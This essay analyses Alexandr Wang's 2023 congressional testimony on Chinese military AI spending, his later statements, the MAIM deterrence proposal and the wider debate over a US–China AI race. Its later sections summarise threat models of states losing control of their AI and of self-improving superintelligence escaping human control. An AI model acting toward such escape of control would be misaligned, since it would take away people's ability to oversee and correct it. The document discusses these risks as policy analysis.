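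CSET cited estimates that the U.S. DoD spent $0.8–1.3 billion on AI in 2020 and a further $1.7–3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Wang left out the second figure, although it was in the same sentence as the first. The omission matters because the Chinese count includes such systems. Autonomous vehicles, most of them aircraft, account for 121 of the 343 contracts, or 35%, and the researchers often couldn't tell whether these were truly autonomous or flown by remote control. Wang also left out the researchers' judgment, from the same passage as the numbers he used, that PLA spending on AI was "likely on par with that of the U.S. military".

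The table shows how much the ratio depends on what is counted. Every row uses the total budgets in Wang's essay, $178 billion for China and $693 billion for the United States.

| What is counted | PLA spending | DoD spending | PLA share of budget ÷ DoD share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang's figures | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | About 5–13 |
| Unmanned systems added to the US side | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | About 1.3–4 |
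| Vehicles removed from the PLA minimum | About $1.0 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | About 3–5 |
| High PLA estimate, unmanned systems on both sides | $4.3 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | About 3.5–7 |

The last row is a generous reading of Wang's case. Equipment and research are different things, so it may make more sense to add the $1.6 billion and the $2.7 billion, for a total of $4.3 billion, than to treat them as the ends of a range. Applying 5% instead of 1.9% to the equipment budget also gives $4.3 billion. About 5% of the contracts awarded by the PLA's own service branches involved AI, although state-owned companies and research institutes awarded most of the contracts in the sample.

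Classified programs could push the total higher. But the PLA would have had to spend between $6 billion and $12 billion to reach ten times the American share with unmanned systems included, which is hard to reconcile with "low billions". The evidence supports a weaker version of Wang's claim, that the PLA gave AI a somewhat larger part of its budget than the DoD did.

A ratio of shares is also a better measure of priorities than of strength. The American budget was nearly four times as large, so the DoD could devote about a quarter of the PLA's share to AI and still match it in dollars, though a dollar buys more in China. The $178 billion used as the denominator for China is lower than the 2021 budget CSET used for its floor, which raises the Chinese share a little. Official Chinese budgets also leave out several kinds of military spending.

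Wang described the shares more loosely as the hearing went on. His essay's figures imply 0.9–1.5% for the PLA, C4ISRNET quoted him as saying 1–1.5%, and he told McCormick "1 to 2 percent". All three ranges rest on data from 2020 or earlier. By the time he testified, the Pentagon had asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about twice the $874 million it sought for 2022 (Elkind, 2023, *Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in 'race to achieve superiority'*). Chinese spending had probably risen too, but Wang had no newer figure for it.

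*Harnessed Lightning* supports other parts of the testimony better. It found PLA orders for components of drone swarms, some of which already seemed to be in limited use, and growing investment in adaptive radar, both of which Wang had mentioned. It also lends some weight to his argument about data, and gives a stronger reason to expect an American data advantage than the number of terabytes. The PLA had struggled to get certain kinds of data for its weapons, such as the radar signatures a system needs to recognize targets, partly because it had so little combat experience.

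### The smaller claims

Four of Wang's other figures came from real sources, but they lost something on the way into his testimony.

The count of 79 Chinese language models came from research institutes under China's science ministry. *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020* (Li and Baptista, 2023) also gave the institutes' yearly numbers for the United States, which add up to 96. China had as many models as the United States in 2021 and one more in the first months of 2023, but the institutes wrote that the United States had "always ranked first". The count included models with as few as a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The head of one of the institutes said that China still had to narrow the gap, according to Asia News Network's *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (2023). Wang presented the Chinese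 count as a sign of China's momentum and didn't give the American count.

**Computer vision.** Wang's 2022 essay discussed the COCO image-recognition leaderboard, which Chinese teams topped, separately from a 2022 contest to detect objects in hazy aerial photographs, in which China also did well. His written statement for the hearing cited the COCO leaderboard as the source for the aerial contest. This looks like a mistake made while shortening the essay, but the leaderboard cannot support the claim about the aerial contest, which has the more obvious military use.

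Wang warned in his statement that the country would need more than eight million people to analyze its satellite and aerial imagery by 2027. The intelligence community's AI strategy, *The AIM Initiative*, gives the year as 2037, ten years later. It quotes an August 2017 speech by Robert Cardillo, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who had projected the growth in imagery and estimated how many people it would take to process all of it.

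A later report supports the underlying complaint, however. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from SCSP, a think tank started by Eric Schmidt, found that American military and intelligence agencies still relied mostly on people to analyze images, even though the technology to automate much of the work was mature.

Reporters treated the 2017 figure of **22 terabytes a day** as new. Gizmodo called it Wang's estimate, and Defense One wrote that the military "currently" collected that much. Defense News reported in 2017 that Lieutenant General Shanahan had originally compared it to five and a half seasons of National Football League video, to show how much there was for people to watch.

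### Censorship and Chinese language models

Wang predicted that China would "squash a lot of the technology" because language models were impossible to censor, but this prediction began to fail within weeks. In August 2023, China let the first eight approved models, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, be released to the public. The list later grew to 117, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. MERICS found many of the models competitive on global leaderboards despite strict rules on training data and output.

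Chinese developers also released many of their models with open weights, which anyone can download and adapt. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes these models spreading around the world. Beijing did censor its chatbots, as Wang expected, but he was wrong to think that it would have to choose between controlling the technology and having it.

Wang's confidence in America's lead in chips has held up better. Chhabra (2025), representing the AI company Anthropic, told senators that the United States led in frontier AI and that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power. He said that of these three, China lagged meaningfully only in computing power, because it could not make advanced AI chips fast enough.

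## What followed, from late 2023 to December 2026

Wang kept warning about China for almost two more years. He addressed senators, a second House committee and, through a newspaper advertisement, President Trump. He proposed a different remedy each time, and he reused some figures with different meanings.

### Later versions of the argument

On 6 December 2023 Wang took part in a Senate forum on AI and national security. His *Written Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2023) reduced AI Overmatch from five pillars to three: investment, data and testing. He asked for $500 million for AI-ready datasets, including $300 million for the DoD, $100 million for testing, and $200 million for each military service to put AI into use. With five services, the total was $1.6 billion, which was far more realistic than the essay's 25% of the Pentagon budget. More than a third of the money would have gone to data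 preparation and testing, which Scale sold.

He corrected one figure from the hearing, now dating the 22 terabytes a day to 2017 and attributing them to one Air Force intelligence activity. But he made another less accurate by attributing the $14.75 billion forecast for the whole Chinese market to China's government alone.

By about mid-2024 Wang sounded discouraged. In ChinaTalk's *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race* he said that AI was spreading through the national security agencies "incredibly slowly" and that he expected little change without a crisis. He had also become worried about spies. A finished model is a file that a thief can copy, and he described how a Google engineer had stolen code by pasting it into Apple Notes and exporting it as PDFs. With security like that at private labs, he said, there was "no way that the United States will win". He was more specific than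 in 2023 about what to watch in China. Huawei was making roughly 100,000 AI chips a quarter to Nvidia's million, and he thought Americans should worry once Nvidia was making only three times as many as Huawei.

The advertisement appeared in The Washington Post on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, with the message "America must win the AI war". Wang told Semafor that the new White House planned to support technology aggressively and was asking industry for ideas (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). The letter behind the advertisement, Scale AI's *win the ai war*, lists five steps, most of them civilian. Wang asked Trump to redirect federal AI spending, review the rules affecting AI workers, make every agency AI-ready by 2027, produce more energy, and have a federal standards agency develop tests for AI.

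Wang's letter used "ten times" again, but with a different meaning. He wrote that China's government "outspends our government by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption", and gave no source. The earlier ratio compared shares of the two countries' military budgets, so it doesn't support this claim about total spending.

Three months later Wang (2025), in *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the two countries were in a "neck-and-neck race". He thought America led in computing power, China led in data, and they were tied in algorithms. His view on data had changed greatly since 2023, when he told the subcommittee that America could build an insurmountable advantage. He now said China was spending billions of dollars a year on AI-ready data, citing Scale's own analysis but not showing the calculation. He proposed a National AI Data Reserve,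 which would extend the Pentagon's central repository to the whole government. He wanted every agency to start a flagship program using AI agents within a year. Scale was already building such agents for governments and companies.

In May 2025, according to CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), Wang said his views had seemed "quite hawkish" in 2022 and 2023 but were now "somewhat mainstream". He was right about the change, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from that year, including Biden's farewell address and a Senate hearing where the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. There is much less reason to credit Wang with the change, because the 2021 commission had made the case before him, and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration probably persuaded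 more people than any witness did.

### Deterrence instead of a race

Between the advertisement and the April testimony, Wang co-authored a quite different proposal with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what happens if one country rushes to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

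"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a country's rush to dominate AI threatens everyone whether or not it succeeds. If the country loses control of its AI, the damage won't stop at its borders. If it keeps control, it may be able to overpower its rivals. The rivals therefore can't safely wait, and they have ways to stop the project, from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. The threat of such attacks should deter any country from trying. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

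This is hard to reconcile with "America must win the AI war", but Wang could consistently favor both a race to use AI and a standoff over superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues still want countries to compete by using AI in their economies and armed forces, and Wang's rule in 2023 was also about adoption.

But he didn't make this distinction in public. A month after the paper, he named the first pillar of his plan for Congress "Dominate". At CSIS he said that AI systems which improve quickly might produce a "winner-take-all sort of dynamic", and described this as part of what was at stake for America. By the paper's logic, an American attempt to win such a contest would provoke Chinese sabotage.

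*Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts MAIM as an alternative to racing, because mutual deterrence slows both sides down, but questions its stability. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike. That is awkward for Wang, who had told ChinaTalk that American labs needed much tighter security. Measures that keep out thieves would also keep out saboteurs, removing the milder threats on which MAIM depends.

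In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that any superpower would act anyway if a rival were turning a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They conclude that it is better to prepare stabilizing measures than to hope the threats never come.

### Meta and the warning of November 2026

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang left Scale to become Meta's chief AI officer and head of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Two years earlier, he had told Congress that artificial general intelligence was "an ill-defined concept".

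On 22 November 2026, Wang posted that "superintelligence is arriving", just after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Wang wrote that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*. He had always used the atomic bomb to show how much was at stake in AI, but now he called it "a homework problem" next to the proof to show how capable AI had become.

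He also said he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control if AI improved itself without constraint. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as writing that this was "equally hard" to imagine if a superintelligence were a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He criticized colleagues in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. Lichtenberg reports that Wang cited two examples of a different path, Meta's decision to delay its Muse model by months and Mark Zuckerberg's call to use most computing power for customers instead of self-improving AI.

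Neither article quotes him on China, and his best-documented views on it still date from spring 2025. The omission matters because the usual objection to slowing down is the fear that China will go ahead anyway, which Wang had spent years promoting. In August, however, Zuckerberg set out how the United States and Meta could win a global AI race against fierce Chinese competition, according to eNCA's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026).

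### What became of the five requests

Much of what Wang asked for in July 2023 was already under way. The request for military AI had risen steeply before the hearing, from roughly $800 million for 2021, according to Transformer, to the $1.8 billion the Biden administration requested in March 2023. The request for 2025 was again $1.8 billion. Wang noted in his December 2023 statement that planning for a budget starts about 18 months before it is published, so the 2026 request was the first that could fully reflect his advice. It included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other vehicles. But the change of administration and more than three years of drone warfare in Ukraine are each a more likely cause than his testimony.

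The timing of the 2024 defense authorization act also makes it unlikely that Wang's testimony had much influence on it. The House passed its version on 14 July 2023, four days before he spoke, the Senate passed its version on 27 July, and Biden signed the final act on 22 December. The bill was not a response to the hearing, though his testimony could still have influenced the negotiations between the chambers.

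The central repository was an old idea too. Wang had said at the hearing that the CDAO had a mandate to create it. In April 2025 he said the DoD was "currently working towards its own version" of a data reserve, so by his account it was still unfinished 21 months after the hearing.

Scale gained most visibly from testing. Besides its 2024 contract with the CDAO, it became the first outside evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute in February 2025, as the interviewer noted at CSIS. Wang had asked for a broader requirement to test every military AI system before deployment. Biden's executive order of October 2023 endorsed testing in proportion to risk, and Wang urged Congress to write that into law, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

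On 28 August 2023, six weeks after the hearing, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a new flagship project, Replicator, which aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Wang's testimony probably didn't prompt it, despite the timing, because six weeks is very short for designing a program of that size and he had not asked for a drone fleet.

Thunderforge is closer to what Wang wanted. Scale won the main contract for it from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, to use AI agents in planning operations. Wang told the think tank CSIS that some of the idea came from wargaming research Scale and CSIS had done together. Scale's influence on the program can therefore be traced to joint research rather than to the hearing. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 named seven flagship projects, including one on AI agents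 for battle management. Wang had proposed a battle planning program in 2022, but by 2026 the idea was common.

Wang's efforts have achieved the least on training. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to produce an AI education strategy in the 2020 defense authorization act, and Wang dropped training from Overmatch within five months of the hearing.

Wang told the committee in April 2025 that no federal agency had "truly made progress implementing AI in any meaningful way". As someone selling AI to the government, he had a reason to exaggerate the delay, but he could hardly have said this if he thought Washington had carried out his plan.

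Scale fared better than the plan did. The $500 million agreement that Bloomberg Government reported in 2026 came after Wang had left and Meta had bought nearly half the company. Transformer points out that Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale, was also among Trump's leading AI officials. This meant that someone who knew Scale's case well was helping to make policy. It doesn't show that Scale placed him there, since he had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, before he joined the company.

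### The dispute over the race

Transformer opens its 2026 article with Wang's advertisement and cites his 2023 testimony as an example of companies selling Washington the idea of a race with China. It notes that Scale and Palantir won large contracts in the same period. For Scale the timing is weak evidence, because the $249 million agreement mentioned in the article dates from January 2022, before the testimony. A better example is OpenAI's Sam Altman, who in 2017 reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

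The article's main evidence is about China's priorities:

- The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, help the economy and cope with an aging population.
- The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.
- Beijing has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power together, which a state project to build AGI would need.
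- Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that does want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

This is good evidence against a Chinese sprint to superintelligence. It is weaker evidence against what Wang told the subcommittee in 2023, because he was talking about how fast each military adopts AI and dismissed predictions about AGI. He has also cited AI+ to support his own argument, telling the House committee in 2025 that China was using its government, industry and military to become the global standard for AI. A plan to put AI to work everywhere fits that reading fairly well, though it fits his talk of a winner-take-all contest much less well.

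The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. This is very probably *When the chips are down*, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites under the names Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. The 2026 work also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and compares the technology companies to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from rivalry and exaggerated foreign threats.

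Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation is concerned with global catastrophic risks and has close links to Anthropic. Its funding doesn't clearly favor one side. Readers might expect it to support warnings about racing, but it also paid for work at RAND and at CSET, the source of Wang's military spending figures. The article names both among the groups that shaped Biden's policy of containing China.

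The best evidence for the race framing is what the PLA writes and buys. China's 2019 defense white paper declared that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In a study of PLA contracts that Wang quoted to the Senate forum, CSET concluded that Chinese advances in AI and autonomy "will create new vulnerabilities" for American and allied forces in the Indo-Pacific. It singled out undersea and aerial vehicles as a possible advantage in combat. American commanders have to prepare for those vehicles whatever Beijing thinks about AGI. People with no software to sell have also supported military AI. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Wang at CSIS and had worked in the Pentagon's AI office, argued in 2018 that Google should not have left Project Maven, although his think tank later worked with Scale.

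Wang later told both the House committee and CSIS that the PLA had signed 81 contracts with language-model companies in the first half of 2024. That figure may include civilian customers, because his written source is a South China Morning Post article about AI in China's public sector, which includes much more than the army.

The military evidence justifies preparing for a capable opponent. It doesn't show that one side must win outright, or that the two have nothing to agree on. Two governments can fear the same dangers without trusting each other. Wang told Matt Gaetz in 2023 that it was "a stretch" to put China and America on the same team, yet his own deterrence proposal, MAIM, assumes that Beijing values its survival and would respond to danger much as Washington would. *Against racing to AGI* observes that MAIM treats the risks of advanced AI and the fear of a rival's decisive advantage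 as the main motives for states to act.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one narrow point, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Transformer. Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

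Describing AI as a race can also weaken the people in China who want limits on it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at the conference remarked that this made things very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails.
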